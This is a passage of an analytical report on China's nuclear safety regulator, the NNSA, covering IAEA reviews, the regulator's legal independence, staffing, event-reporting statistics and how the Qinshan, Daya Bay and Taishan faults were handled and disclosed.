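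That explanation does not cover the last two items, which are largely the NNSA's own responsibility. In 2010 the reviewers found that some regulations and guides would still be more than fifteen years old even after the NNSA completed its five-year revision programme. They also found that China had put off some rules because it expected the IAEA to change its standards. Work on the research reactor rules had stalled because the NNSA considered the IAEA's published guidance an insufficient basis for its own. The team advised going ahead without waiting.

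The following year the NNSA nevertheless chose to wait for the IAEA again, this time over its operation code. The 2025 advice suggests that the difficulty persists. It looks more like dependence on the standards than indifference to them, since an indifferent regulator would hardly delay its own rules to wait for the next edition. A regulator that has internalized the purpose of a standard should be able to write a rule for its research reactors before the IAEA supplies a model. The NNSA eventually showed more of that confidence when it rewrote the operation code.

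The findings on safety culture are more troubling. The 2010 IAEA team wrote that the principle of "safety first, quality first" was embedded in the culture of China's government, regulators and industry. But it found that the NNSA made no specific assessments of safety culture, and that its quality assurance reviewers all had technical backgrounds. From twelve days of meetings with senior people, the team could learn that they knew the principle and spoke about it with conviction, but not how a welder or a control room shift behaved.

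Similarly, in 2025 Foy credited China with "promoting a healthy nuclear safety culture", while his team recommended that the regulator set up a comprehensive programme to oversee it. The NNSA had run a publicity campaign on safety culture in 2014. An oversight programme is meant to find out whether people act on the message, because publicity can simply teach them what the regulator wants to hear.

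### Questions from other governments

The Convention on Nuclear Safety gives foreign regulators another way to question China. The NNSA manages China's participation in the treaty, even though its own work is under discussion. Many countries give their regulator this role because it knows the subject best. As a result, other governments see Chinese nuclear safety largely as the NNSA presents it.

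Questioners can look for gaps in the national reports. China's first report, in 1998, did not explain Daya Bay's large loss of output in 1995, which a foreign engineer could notice and ask about. When China files late, as it did for the 2026 meeting, the questioners have less time to find such gaps. The debates are confidential, so an outsider cannot easily tell how hard they pressed.

China has also helped to run the process. Li Ganjie, the head of the NNSA, presided over the parties' review meeting in Vienna in April 2011, less than a month after the tsunami struck Fukushima. He also hosted the IRRS teams in the summer of 2010 and in 2016. A regulator in that position has a professional reputation to protect among his foreign counterparts, a kind of pressure Johnston called social influence.

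Contact was more limited at lower levels. The 2010 reviewers found that the NNSA took an active part in the IAEA's standards committees and peer reviews, but spent only about 1.5 per cent of its budget on international work. Restrictions on foreign travel also limited its staff. The China Atomic Energy Authority submitted reports of Chinese incidents to the IAEA's international database, and the NNSA was not required to contribute. The IAEA team recommended giving the NNSA that job because it feared that other countries were receiving too little detail about significant events to learn from them.

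## How independent is the regulator?

After leading the IAEA's 2025 mission, Mark Foy credited China with "a capable and independent regulatory body" (China Daily, 2025). Hibbs (2018) had been less confident in *The Future of Nuclear Power in China*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Hibbs argued that without an effective law that China enforced, its regulator would remain open to "arbitrary political and bureaucratic interference" from above.

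These views conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator can be independent of one party but not another. The NNSA might be able to stop a power company from starting a reactor but be unable to resist the government that owns the company. A law that calls the regulator independent is also not enough if the regulator has no experts of its own.

The IAEA's reviews are less useful on independence than on most other subjects. The 2010 team recorded no findings on it, so the 2016 follow-up team had nothing to check. The 2016 team wrote that the NNSA worked "in an independent and effective manner", but the two passages of its report that deal with independence contain only a note that there were no earlier findings. Yet according to the IAEA, the 2010 team had also urged the government to turn the NNSA into "a real integrated regulatory Authority", and the word "real" suggests that the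 reviewers thought it was not yet one.

### From the science commission to the environment ministry

In 1984 the government placed the NNSA under the State Science and Technology Commission, which set research policy and ran no power plants. This separated the regulator from the nuclear industry and power ministries, which wanted to build plants, a decade before the Convention on Nuclear Safety required such a separation. Japan's regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the Fukushima accident happened.

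In 1998 the government merged or abolished many central bodies and moved the NNSA into the State Environmental Protection Administration. The NNSA kept its name and its licensing powers, but in practice it became a department of a larger organisation. In 2003 the environmental administration took over supervision of radioactive sources from the health ministry. The administration became a full ministry, the Ministry of Environmental Protection, in 2008, and the government reorganised it as the Ministry of Ecology and Environment in 2018. One of the ministry's vice ministers heads the NNSA. In 2025 this was Dong Baotong, according to World Nuclear News.

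These changes put the NNSA under a more senior body but did not make it a separate agency. In 2010 a single department of the ministry handled all its nuclear safety work. The 2010 team wanted a vice minister in charge whose main job was safety regulation, and regional offices that reported to one coordinating body.

By 2016 the government had split the department into three. One coordinates the work and handles emergencies and equipment, another oversees power plants and research reactors, and the third covers fuel, waste, radiation sources and uranium mining. Six regional offices report to the NNSA's head. The ministry's departments still provide personnel, finance, legal and publicity services. The IAEA team closed the recommendation because the NNSA could now perform all its functions. The team did not say that the NNSA had become a separate authority, and the 2010 team had not asked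 for that.

An environment ministry is a fairly safe place for a nuclear regulator because it runs no reactors and sells no electricity. It is not completely neutral, because it is also responsible for air quality, and Chinese officials told the 2016 reviewers that the government wanted nuclear power to replace fossil fuels in order to reduce air pollution. That could make the ministry reluctant to slow construction, though there is some evidence that it has not. Xu Yi-chong, a professor at Griffith University in Australia, wrote in Global Asia (2012) that the ministry tended to be cautious about safety and had warned about the speed of expansion.

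### Who outranks whom

Xu's article, *Nuclear Power in China*, describes many bodies besides the regulator that had a say in nuclear decisions. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, approved large projects. The National Energy Administration planned the energy supply and pushed for more reactors because the country was short of electricity. The China Atomic Energy Authority, part of the industry ministry, represented China at the IAEA. Another commission owned the nuclear companies on the state's behalf and wanted them to be profitable. According to Xu, it was unclear which body could approve what, so the State Council decided on each plant individually.

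Provincial investment could also put pressure on the regulator. From 2006 to 2011, officials at Taohuajiang, a proposed inland site in Hunan, spent heavily on roads, power lines and water supply while scientists were still debating whether China should build nuclear plants inland. The officials then used this investment to bargain with Beijing. The State Council did not give way, but a regulator judging such a site would have known how much money the province stood to lose.

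Chinese officials and the heads of large state companies are ranked on the same scale, and the Communist Party's organisation department appoints the senior people in both groups. An official has difficulty giving orders to someone of higher rank. Xu wrote that the chiefs of the large state companies outranked the people who were supposed to regulate them. But in the same article, Xu gave the president of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) the same rank as the head of the NNSA, though with a longer career and better connections. The CNNC president had previously run the China Atomic Energy Authority and been a deputy head of the National Energy Administration.

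The two statements are consistent if the first refers to regulators below the vice minister, such as department directors and the heads of regional offices, who deal with the companies day to day. A regional director who wants to halt work at a CNNC plant can use the NNSA's legal power, but if the company complains to Beijing, he probably needs the vice minister's support.

Xu also thought that competition between the nuclear companies weakened the regulator, because different government agencies supported different companies. This part of the argument is less convincing. In Japan, by Xu's own account, a close-knit "nuclear village" of companies and officials dominated the industry. Rival companies have a reason to expose each other's weaknesses, as when the AP1000's importer criticised the CPR-1000. A regulator can use such criticism if it takes the critic's interests into account.

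### The Nuclear Safety Law

The *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* gave the NNSA a firmer legal basis than the earlier regulations, which the State Council could change without the legislature's approval. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the law on 1 September 2017, and it came into force on 1 January 2018.

Article 4 lists "independent regulation" among seven principles for nuclear safety work, but the law does not define the term. It does not give the regulator's head a fixed term of office, guarantee the regulator's budget, or forbid other officials to tell it how to decide on a licence, all of which are common ways to protect a regulator from the government above it.

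The law does more to protect the NNSA from the companies. An operator needs the NNSA's licence to build, run or dismantle a plant. Inspectors may enter a site, read its records, question its staff and demand corrections on the spot. The NNSA may also adjust the terms of an operating licence when standards change, so a company cannot rely on the rules in force when its reactor started.

Article 33 requires the NNSA to assign technical reviews to organisations that have no conflict of interest with the applicant. In 2010, a CNNC institute was checking safety calculations for fuel factories, including several that CNNC ran. By 2016, the NNSA was already requiring outside experts to declare that they had no conflict of interest and to avoid work that might create one. The law added a fine of 200,000 to 1 million yuan for organisations that give false technical conclusions.

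The law sets no time limit for the NNSA's technical review of a licence application, in which it settles the difficult questions about pumps and containments. The NNSA must decide on the licence within twenty days, but that period starts only when the review is complete. Sanmen's hurried reviewers would therefore have had no legal duty to finish by the builder's date.

The fines for operators are small. Running a reactor without a licence costs between 1 million and 5 million yuan, and failing to set up a quality assurance system costs at most 1 million. Hibbs's figures imply a guaranteed price for nuclear electricity of about 0.44 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power therefore sells

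1,000,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.44 yuan ≈ 10.6 million yuan

of electricity a day. The largest fine in the law is worth less than twelve hours of sales, and the maximum for having no quality assurance system is worth a little over two.

Paying a fine would cost a company less than shutting a reactor for a day's repair, but the law also provides stronger penalties. The NNSA can confiscate what a company earned from unlicensed operation, and it can halt construction or operation at a plant that refuses to correct certain violations. It can also fine the responsible managers personally, up to 200,000 yuan for the worst offences. The regulator's power over a company comes from the threat of a shutdown, which works only if the company believes the NNSA would carry it out.

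Military nuclear work falls outside the law, and the State Council and the Central Military Commission make separate rules for it.

### The Atomic Energy Law

Drafters had completed an atomic energy bill by 1986, but it took another 39 years to become law. The legislature put such a law on its five-year plan in the 1990s and on three more plans from 2013 onwards, according to NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The government published a draft for comment in 2018, and the standing committee held readings in April 2024, April 2025 and September 2025. In May 2025, an IAEA mission came to advise on nuclear legislation and ran the agency's first national training course on nuclear law in China. The standing committee adopted the law on 12 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 January 2026.

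The main drafters of the Atomic Energy Law were the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the China Atomic Energy Authority. The 2016 IAEA team had described the Authority as an advocate for the nuclear industry, and had therefore asked China to make sure that the new law would not conflict with or restrict the NNSA's powers. It advised China to cover safety only in the Nuclear Safety Law.

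China did not follow this advice. The Atomic Energy Law has a chapter on safety supervision. Article 38 repeats the seven principles of 2017, including independent regulation, but has both the nuclear safety regulator and the nuclear industry authority regulate nuclear safety, each within its own duties. The industry authority is also responsible for developing the industry.

| What the IAEA team asked for in 2016 | What the laws provide |
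|---|---|
| Operators bear the prime responsibility for safety | The 2017 law gives the operator "overall responsibility" |
| The regulator's independence stated unequivocally | Both laws name "independent regulation" as a principle, and neither defines it |
| The regulator kept separate from bodies whose interests could sway it | Only the NNSA licenses reactors, but the industry authority has a share in safety regulation |
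| Transparency | The 2017 law requires the NNSA to publish information on licences and its inspection reports, apart from secrets |
| Safety left out of the Atomic Energy Law | The 2025 law has a chapter on it |

The harm Article 38 does depends on what "its own duties" covers. The industry authority already had some safety-related tasks under the 2017 law, such as coordinating spent fuel transport and preparing the national emergency plan. If Article 38 only acknowledges these, little has changed, and the NNSA still decides whether a reactor may start. But the article does not list the duties or provide a way to resolve disagreements between the two bodies. The 2016 reviewers had seen two authorities supervising the same irradiation plant near Beijing without coordinating.

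The new law also confirms that the NNSA has several superiors. Article 3 requires everyone engaged in nuclear research, development or use to uphold Communist Party leadership. The energy authority manages nuclear power and draws up the national plan for it, and the State Council approves each plant.

The 2025 Atomic Energy Law has its own penalties, mostly for offences that concern the industry authority. A company that imports nuclear goods and then breaks the undertakings attached to them can be fined 10 million yuan, twice the maximum for running a reactor without a licence. Managers can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. Where the law sets no penalty, other laws apply, so most safety offences at reactors still carry the lower fines set in 2017.

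### Staff and money

Hibbs reported that before Fukushima, Western governments doubted that the NNSA could enforce quality standards, because it could not compete with the state companies for staff, money or influence. The NNSA had about 300 staff in total at a time when the company behind Daya Bay estimated that it would need 13,000 trained engineers, scientists and technicians between 2008 and 2013, far more than the universities could supply.

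According to Xu, the State Council promised after Fukushima to raise that number to 1,200. The IAEA recorded the progress made by 2016.

| | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 59 | 85 |
| Regional offices | 100 | 331 |
| Technical centre in Beijing | 162 | 600 |
| Total | 321 | 1,016 |
| Reactors in operation | 10 | 32 |
| Staff per operating reactor | 32 | 32 |

The regulator's staff more than tripled in six years, but so did the number of reactors, so the number of staff per reactor did not change. Most of the new people went to the technical centre, where the 2010 reviewers had found too few analysts to check the companies' calculations. Headquarters, which makes the decisions, grew by less than half.

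Reactors under construction also need inspectors and reviewers. Including the 24 that China was building in 2016 lowers that year's ratio to about 18 staff per reactor. In 2010, when China was already building more than twenty reactors, the ratio on the same basis was no higher than 11. The NNSA was therefore better staffed for its whole workload in 2016, mainly because the halt after Fukushima had slowed the start of new projects while recruitment continued.

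Recruitment then slowed and construction resumed. According to Willis, the NNSA had 1,100 employees in 2020, short of the 1,200 promised in 2011. That was about 22 for each of China's roughly 50 operating reactors. Willis puts the workforce at a third of the American regulator's, which implies about 35 people for each American reactor. The comparison is rough because the two regulators have different duties and may count their staff differently. The American fleet is also old and includes many designs, whereas China repeats a few designs but has far more plants under construction.

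China had 59 reactors in operation and 35 under construction at the end of 2025, according to *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* (Nye, 2026). The NNSA would have needed about 1,900 staff to return to 32 people per operating reactor. If it still had 1,100, it had about 19 per operating reactor, or fewer than 12 counting the plants under construction. Its actual staff probably numbered between 1,100 and 1,900, since it was still short of people in 2025. According to the IAEA, Foy said that the programme's growth would require China to recruit and train "a significant number" of additional regulators.

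Pay used to make it harder for the NNSA to recruit staff. Chinese officials told the reviewers in 2016 that civil servants' salaries had risen steadily since 2010, while some salaries at state companies, including the nuclear plants, had fallen. A vacancy at the NNSA could attract hundreds of applicants. But they were not necessarily experienced, and it takes years to train someone to challenge an accident calculation.

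The budget for nuclear and radiation safety regulation rose from 11 million yuan in 2010 to 45 million in 2016. The 2016 budget works out to about 44,000 yuan (less than US$7,000) per staff member, which can hardly include salaries, so these figures are a better guide to growth than to what China spends on regulation. The larger investment was a 749 million yuan research centre where the NNSA could run its own tests and calculations. The National Development and Reform Commission approved it in February 2013, and construction began at the end of 2015. The centre should have made the regulator less dependent on the companies' experts, but the NNSA had to get the money from the same commission that planned the industry's growth.

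### Power from above

Hibbs and Xu both attribute the NNSA's weakness more to politics than to engineering. According to Hibbs, the government and the Communist Party control the nuclear programme's funding, senior appointments, choice of technology and oversight. Xu saw "a huge gap" between what the rules required and what officials could put into practice, and argued that China lacked the clear division of powers that would let a regulator stand up to a well-connected company. If they are right, a better law would not help much, because the people who could overrule the NNSA also decide how far the law applies.

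China's leaders, however, have good reason to support the regulator. They have staked a large part of the country's energy policy on nuclear power, and a serious accident would threaten both the programme and their own standing. A Chinese planning expert told Hibbs in 2016, "The more reactors we have, the greater our liability." After Fukushima the government cut its 2020 target for nuclear capacity from 70 gigawatts to 58 and wrote the supervision of nuclear facilities into its national security law. According to China Daily, Karine Herviou, the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, said in 2025 that the reviewers had recognised the government's "unequivocal support" for a strong regulator.

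Support from the country's leaders probably makes the NNSA stronger against the companies than its formal rank suggests. The president of CNNC may have better connections than the head of the NNSA, but he will hesitate to use them if the leaders have said safety comes first. This support doesn't help the NNSA when the leaders themselves want a reactor finished. It can also fade. The promise of 1,200 staff came in the months after Fukushima, and nine years later the NNSA was still about a hundred short.

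Foreign safety experts told Hibbs that they had seen evidence of the NNSA preventing licensing in some cases and halting actions by plant owners on safety grounds. They had little reason to flatter the regulator, and their account contradicts the view that it could only approve what the companies wanted. But Hibbs names no plant, date or company, so it is unclear whether the NNSA delayed a billion-dollar reactor for a year or only made an operator repeat a test.

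The better-documented cases are less clear evidence of the regulator's independence. The company and its contractor stopped work themselves over the missing steel at Daya Bay. It is uncertain whether the NNSA ordered the long shutdown over the slow control rods. At Sanmen, the NNSA attached conditions to the construction permit but did not delay it.

The State Council, rather than the NNSA, decided on the largest stoppage, the halt to new approvals after Fukushima. Xu reports that the State Council also held back four projects it had already approved, which were due to start in 2011.

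In ordinary cases, too, the State Council authorises a project before the NNSA decides whether to issue the construction permit. According to Nye, no project authorised by the State Council has ever been cancelled. This could mean that planners drop unsafe projects early, perhaps on the NNSA's advice about the site, or that the NNSA finds it very hard to refuse a plant the State Council has already endorsed. The record of approvals is consistent with both explanations, though one would expect some refusals over four decades from a regulator that was free to refuse.

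The NNSA would not control how many plants it has to supervise even if it could refuse any single one. On 27 April 2025 the State Council approved ten reactors at once. At the 2016 ratio of regulatory staff to reactors, these ten will need about 320 staff once they are running, as many as the whole NNSA had in 2010.

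## Do the plants follow the standards, and are faults disclosed?

In April 2026 the head of the NNSA, Dong Baotong, said the safety performance of China's reactors had "consistently remained at world-leading levels", China Daily reported. Most of the figures behind that claim come from the plants, which record their own errors and supply the data used to score them.

### One event per reactor

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0 to 7. Level 0 covers deviations with no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated level 7.

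The National Nuclear Safety Administration lists events plant by plant in its annual reports. Its report for 2017, *国家核安全局2017年报* (2019), lists 40 operating events at power plants, all at level 0, and another 13 during construction. China then had 37 commercial reactors. It had 59 by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026). CGN Power, the listed arm of the company behind Daya Bay, ran 28 of them and had no event at level 2 or above that year, according to Bulletin Express' *CGN Power's 2025 ESG Report Highlights 232.65 TWh Clean Output*. This doesn't cover levels 0 and 1, where nearly all events fall.

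European plants report many more events. The French figures below come from the 2024 annual report of ASN, France's nuclear regulator at the time, and the Spanish figures come from *Sucesos en centrales nucleares españolas*, a summary by Spain's regulator, CSN.

| Country and year | Reactors | Reported safety events | Events per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 | 37 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 34 | 4.9 |
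| France, 2024 | 57 | 756 | 13.3 |

The three countries have different rules on what a plant must report, and many French reactors are forty years old, so the table does not show that Chinese plants are twelve times safer than French ones. The types of events are more informative than the totals. At seven Chinese plants where the NNSA lists 19 events for 2017, five events, or about a quarter, involved a reactor shutdown or a shutdown signal. Two of the five were at a Tianwan unit still in its start-up phase, and another was at Hongyanhe, where seaweed clogged the screens that filter seawater. In France, shutdowns made up 40 of 756 events, or about a twentieth, while 374 were actual or possible breaches of the plant's operating limits.

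Chinese plants report fewer events than French ones, and the gap is widest for small lapses that only the plant's own staff can see. It is narrower for sudden shutdowns, which are hard to hide because the grid loses a thousand megawatts. Better operation alone should make every kind of event rarer by roughly the same factor. The Chinese sample is small, but the pattern suggests that China either sets a higher threshold for reporting or hears about fewer of its minor errors.

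The comparison is clearest between Daya Bay and Gravelines in northern France, because Daya Bay's design was modelled on two of the six Gravelines reactors. In 2025 Gravelines reported eleven events at level 1 and one at level 2, according to ASNR, the body that replaced ASN that year. In 2017 no events were reported at the six Daya Bay and Ling Ao reactors, even at level 0. These reactors are about ten to thirty years younger than those at Gravelines and may have had an unusually good year, but under-reporting could also explain the lack of events.

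ASN, the French nuclear regulator, warned that its event figures "do not in themselves constitute a safety indicator" and encouraged operators to report more. In 2024, 77 of the 1,124 rated events at French nuclear sites, which include factories and research reactors, were above level 0. At the same rate, about three of China's 40 events would have been above level 0. None were, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

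### What the small events were

The Chinese list is short but useful because the NNSA gives a cause for each event. The plants attributed seven of the 19 events to people or management and twelve to equipment. Ningde had seven events, four of them caused by human error. Someone there contaminated a floor by opening the wrong valve while helping to take a sample.

At Hongyanhe, part of a reactor's protection system remained unable to trigger after the permitted repair time had passed. This broke the rule illustrated earlier with a backup pump, which requires the plant to repair out-of-service equipment within the deadline or put the reactor in a safe state. The plant reported the breach, and the NNSA published it.

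Workers at Fangjiashan, next to Qinshan 1, are supposed to check that the large hatch through which equipment enters the containment is airtight each time they close it. In November 2017, after hearing of a similar problem elsewhere, the plant searched its old records and found eight closures without a test since October 2015. Staff had not followed a written rule, and neither the plant nor its inspectors had noticed for two years. However, the plant looked for the fault without a leak to prompt it, and reported it even though nobody outside was likely to discover it.

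Operators can also ask to depart temporarily from their operating limits. In 2017 the NNSA approved at least eight such requests at Daya Bay, Ling Ao, Qinshan II, Hongyanhe and Ningde. One let Daya Bay deal with corroded fire-water pipes, and another let Qinshan II take two auxiliary transformers out of service. Regulators elsewhere grant similar exemptions. An operator that asks first is treating the limit as binding, but the published list gives the title of each approval without the reasons for it.

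### High scores

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) scores each reactor out of 100, using measures such as output, unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety equipment, the condition of the fuel and workers' radiation doses. In 2023, 33 of 54 Chinese reactors scored 100, according to *China Country Review* (2025), a presentation published by the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI). SeeTao's *The level of safe operation of nuclear power is leading the world* (2026) reports that China's industry association put the number for 2025 at more than 40. Zheng's *Role in global nuclear power continues to grow* (2025) reports that Chinese reactors made up 43 per cent of the world's highest-rated units, though China has only about a seventh of all reactors.

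These scores are good evidence that the plants run reliably. China has many new reactors with standard designs and plenty of trained staff, and such reactors should do well. But the score rewards output, so a plant loses points if it stops to investigate a doubtful reading. The score also doesn't reveal skipped tests or forged signatures. WANO's teams visit plants and watch people work, but their reports are confidential. China has sometimes published more than it had to. It attached its reactors' WANO indicators for 2013 to 2015 and a list of operating events to its seventh report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

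### Watching people work

Each of the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions examines one plant. The government invites the team, which usually stays two to three weeks. The team compares the plant's practice with the IAEA's safety standards and discusses problems with the staff who deal with them. The plant can then correct factual errors in the draft report. A smaller team normally returns within two years to see what has changed. The IAEA has sent such teams to China since the country's first plants were under construction, and Daya Bay received them in the 1990s.

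In June 2025 an IAEA team of 15 spent 17 days at San'ao in Zhejiang province, where CGN was building two Hualong One reactors. This was a "pre-OSART" mission, which takes place before a plant loads its first fuel. According to the IAEA (2025), the team saw a strong commitment to safety from the plant's management and praised several digital tools, including an AI system for examining X-ray films of welds.

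The team's three published recommendations concern work below management level. The team asked the plant's leaders to train staff in techniques for preventing mistakes, such as having a second person confirm an action before the first one takes it. It also asked the plant to complete its severe accident guidelines and its procedures for mobile pumps and generators. The NNSA had required such equipment since 2012, but San'ao had no fuel on site yet, so unfinished procedures were less serious there than at a running plant.

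The third recommendation was for staff to comply consistently with the rules for working on or near live electrical equipment. San'ao had these rules, but some workers evidently did not follow them, even with foreign experts on site. This is a small example of a plant adopting a standard without always following it. The lapse also counts slightly in the plant's favour, because workers would probably have followed the rules if the plant had staged its work for the visitors.

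An OSART mission can't determine whether a plant is safe. The IAEA says a mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor a design review, and does not replace a full assessment. Because the date is agreed in advance, the team is also unlikely to see a plant under pressure to restart.

### "Zero tolerance"

In a public speech in 2010, NNSA head Li Ganjie warned that minor incidents were frequent and that human mistakes caused about two-thirds of them, according to Global Asia. In the 2017 sample, human or management causes accounted for 37 per cent. The lower share may reflect better training, but plants assign the causes themselves and can record a pump failure caused by poor maintenance as an equipment fault.

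In 2014 the NNSA (国家核安全局) began an industry-wide campaign to promote safety culture, promising "zero tolerance" for breaking procedures and concealing or falsifying information. This wording suggests that the NNSA had already encountered such conduct. In 2015 it made the campaign part of a nationwide inspection. The inspection plan called for plants to search for hazards themselves, and for spot checks and supervisory visits.

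One case from those years is close to what the campaign was meant to prevent. In March 2015, during an outage at Yangjiang 1 in Guangdong, operators made an error that stopped, for several minutes, a pump that was removing decay heat from the reactor. They covered it up. The authorities found out, penalised the staff involved and published the case in 2016. The pause did no harm, because heat builds up slowly in a reactor that has been shut down for some time. The concealment was worse than the mistake because it kept other plants from learning from the event.

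The regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), has also punished suppliers. It reported taking action in 2017 against 12 of the 193 companies licensed to design, make, install or test nuclear safety equipment. The report's overview doesn't list their offences, so it is unclear how many had falsified weld or inspection records. In March 2017 the NNSA allowed China Nuclear Industry 23 Construction, a large state-owned builder of nuclear plants, to resume making safety equipment, and in July it did the same for a pump manufacturer in Dalian. The list of approvals doesn't give the reasons they had stopped. The NNSA also penalised reactor operators, the licensed staff who run the controls, and circulated their names or cases within the industry.

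Falsification in a factory is harder to catch than an operator's error. An inspector who arrives a month after a weld is made sees a certificate and an X-ray film, and a dishonest contractor can submit a film of one good weld as evidence for several others. The software that the IAEA's team praised at San'ao may help because a computer can compare thousands of images for duplicates, but it cannot detect a bad weld that nobody photographed.

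The NNSA carried out 84 inspections of domestic suppliers in 2017, ten of them specifically on safety culture. In 2010, IAEA reviewers had found that it did no safety-culture inspections of suppliers. The NNSA still inspected few foreign factories, and in 2017 it inspected one foreign company, Andritz of Austria, out of 178 on its register.

Hou Yingdong, a ministry official, told reporters in April 2025 that NNSA inspectors supervised key activities at the plants around the clock and that the agency strictly reviewed operators' qualifications (Zhang, *China Has Effective Nuclear Safety System, Ministry Says*). Lam and colleagues had been less confident about the industry's safety culture.

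Three faults at Chinese reactors give better evidence of how a plant and its regulator behave when a fault is serious, expensive and embarrassing than routine statistics do.

### Qinshan 1, 1998

Qinshan 1 had been generating electricity for less than seven years when an outage in mid-1998 revealed damage inside the reactor vessel. Later accounts blamed vibration from the flow of coolant, which shook structures below the core, including tubes that guide measuring instruments, until some of them broke. Loose parts then damaged some of the fuel. The containment and the cooling circuit stayed intact, and there was no sign of harm to the public.

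The repair was difficult because the broken parts were highly radioactive and lay under water at the bottom of the vessel. China's nuclear industry had designed and built Qinshan itself, but it hired the American company Westinghouse to repair it. The plant stayed shut for about fourteen months, until the autumn of 1999.

The operator and the Chinese authorities knew about the damage in 1998, and Westinghouse must have known by the time it took on the work. The public seems to have heard only in the summer of 1999, mainly through foreign news reports. By then the reactor had been out of service for about a year. Chinese officials then confirmed the shutdown. The NNSA supervised the repair and let the plant restart, but it does not appear to have announced the fault.

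The technical response was sound. The owner accepted more than a year without income and brought in a foreign competitor to do the work properly, although by then the reactor probably could not have run safely. Disclosure was about as bad as it could be for an event that hurt nobody. The reactor was one of only three in the country, so its loss could not be hidden from grid operators, the industry or the government, but the public did not know. China had no Nuclear Safety Law at the time, and the Convention did not require it to inform the public.

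### Daya Bay, 2010

The next fault, detected on 23 May 2010, was far smaller. Instruments at Daya Bay's unit 2 showed a slight rise in the radioactivity of the cooling water. The likely cause was a tiny defect in one of the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Such defects occur from time to time at most plants. They let radioactive gases and iodine escape into the cooling water, but the coolant circuit and the containment still hold them in.

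A plant can keep running with a fuel leak as long as the coolant's radioactivity stays within a limit. If a steam generator tube broke, coolant could leak into the steam circuit and some of its radioactivity could reach the open air. The accident calculations assume that the coolant's radioactivity was within that limit when the tube broke. Daya Bay was well below its limit, and the operator kept the reactor running.

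The public found out three weeks later, in mid-June, after Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported a leak. CLP, which owns a quarter of the plant, then confirmed that a fuel tube was probably defective. It said no radioactivity had escaped from the plant and the event was too minor for international reporting rules to apply. Both statements appear to have been correct. But people in Hong Kong had learned of a problem at their nearest nuclear plant from a foreign broadcaster, and politicians and newspapers there complained for days.

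On 23 October of the same year, during an outage at unit 1, workers found a flaw in a pipe in the system that removes decay heat. A few of them received small radiation doses. The operator rated the event level 1, and the public learned of it in mid-November, again about three weeks later. This delay was harder to excuse because level 1 is above the reporting threshold and the company had already seen the reaction in June.

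The plant's owners then changed the arrangements under pressure from Hong Kong, where the press was free and the power company CLP had to keep its customers' trust. They promised that from January 2011 they would announce even minor events at Daya Bay and Ling Ao within two working days of confirming them, through CLP's nuclear investment company. China's safety regulations had not required this, and neither the NNSA nor the IAEA had brought it about.

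### Taishan, 2021

CGN owns 51 per cent of Taishan, the plant with the first working EPR, and EDF owns 30 per cent. Framatome, an EDF subsidiary, designed the reactor. This ownership affected disclosure in 2021.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | EDF learns of a fuel problem after the first refuelling |
| 5 April 2021 | A small release of radioactive gas; the authorities publish it within days as level 0 |
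| Early June | Framatome asks the US Department of Energy for permission to use American expertise |
| 14 June | CNN reports on Framatome's request |
| 16 June | China's environment ministry confirms damaged fuel |
| 22 July | EDF says it would have shut such a reactor down in France |
| 30 July | CGN announces a shutdown |
| August 2022 | The reactor returns to the grid |

Framatome needed American permission because some of the help it wanted to provide depended on American technology, and the US government had put CGN on an export blacklist in 2019. In its letter, Framatome warned of an "imminent radiological threat" and said that the NNSA had more than doubled a safety limit as the number of failed fuel rods grew, and that the plant would otherwise have had to shut down. According to CNN's account of the letter, the reactor had reached 90 per cent of the new limit by the end of May.

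Framatome's alarming language should be discounted somewhat. US rules on nuclear exports allow a company to give urgent help in a current or imminent radiological emergency, so Framatome had a legal reason to describe the situation in those words. American officials told CNN they did not think the plant was at crisis level. EDF, which had the same information, reported only a build-up of gases in the coolant.

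The ministry replied two days after CNN's report. It put the number of damaged rods at about five out of more than 60,000, called such damage common, and said that nothing had leaked into the environment. An EPR core holds 241 fuel assemblies with 265 rods each, or 63,865 in all, so five rods are about 0.008 per cent. The design allowed for damage to 0.25 per cent, or about 160 rods. The ministry's count of five was an estimate, because nobody can inspect the rods while the reactor is running and engineers have to infer the number of leaks from the gases in the cooling water.

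The ministry denied that the NNSA had raised the permitted level of radiation outside the plant. It explained that the NNSA had reviewed and approved a limit for gases in the reactor's coolant, and that this limit had nothing to do with measurements outside. This corrected CNN, which had wrongly described the limit as one for radiation outside the plant. But the ministry did not answer Framatome's main point, that the limit had gone up while the fuel was getting worse. It did not publish the old limit, the new one or the safety analysis behind the change.

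Raising such a limit can be legitimate. Designers often set the first value cautiously, and a new calculation may show that doses from an accident would stay within the law even if the coolant were more radioactive at the start. If the NNSA had such a calculation, it could have published it. The decision looks bad because it came when the operator needed the higher limit to keep selling electricity. Under the tests set out at the start of this report, a waiver granted when a plant faces shutdown counts as evidence against internalisation. This decision is the best-documented candidate for such a waiver in the Chinese record, although the reactor apparently stayed within every limit then in force.

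EDF said on 22 July that under its procedures in France it would have shut the reactor down to examine the fuel and stop the damage from spreading, but that the decision at Taishan belonged to the joint company, which CGN controlled. Eight days later CGN stopped the reactor after what it described as long discussions between French and Chinese engineers. CGN said it was acting out of caution and maintained that the plant was safe.

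The outage lasted more than twelve months. At the electricity price used earlier to calculate fines, a 1,750-megawatt reactor sells about 18 million yuan of power a day, so the shutdown cost the owners roughly 7 billion yuan in sales. Inspectors found mechanical wear on parts of the fuel assemblies, which EDF said it had also seen at reactors in France. The NNSA allowed the plant to restart with changed fuel. The owners bore this cost for a fault that had not broken any limit. But they shut the reactor down after six weeks of foreign headlines and public disagreement from their own partner, so the shutdown is not evidence of what they would have done in private.

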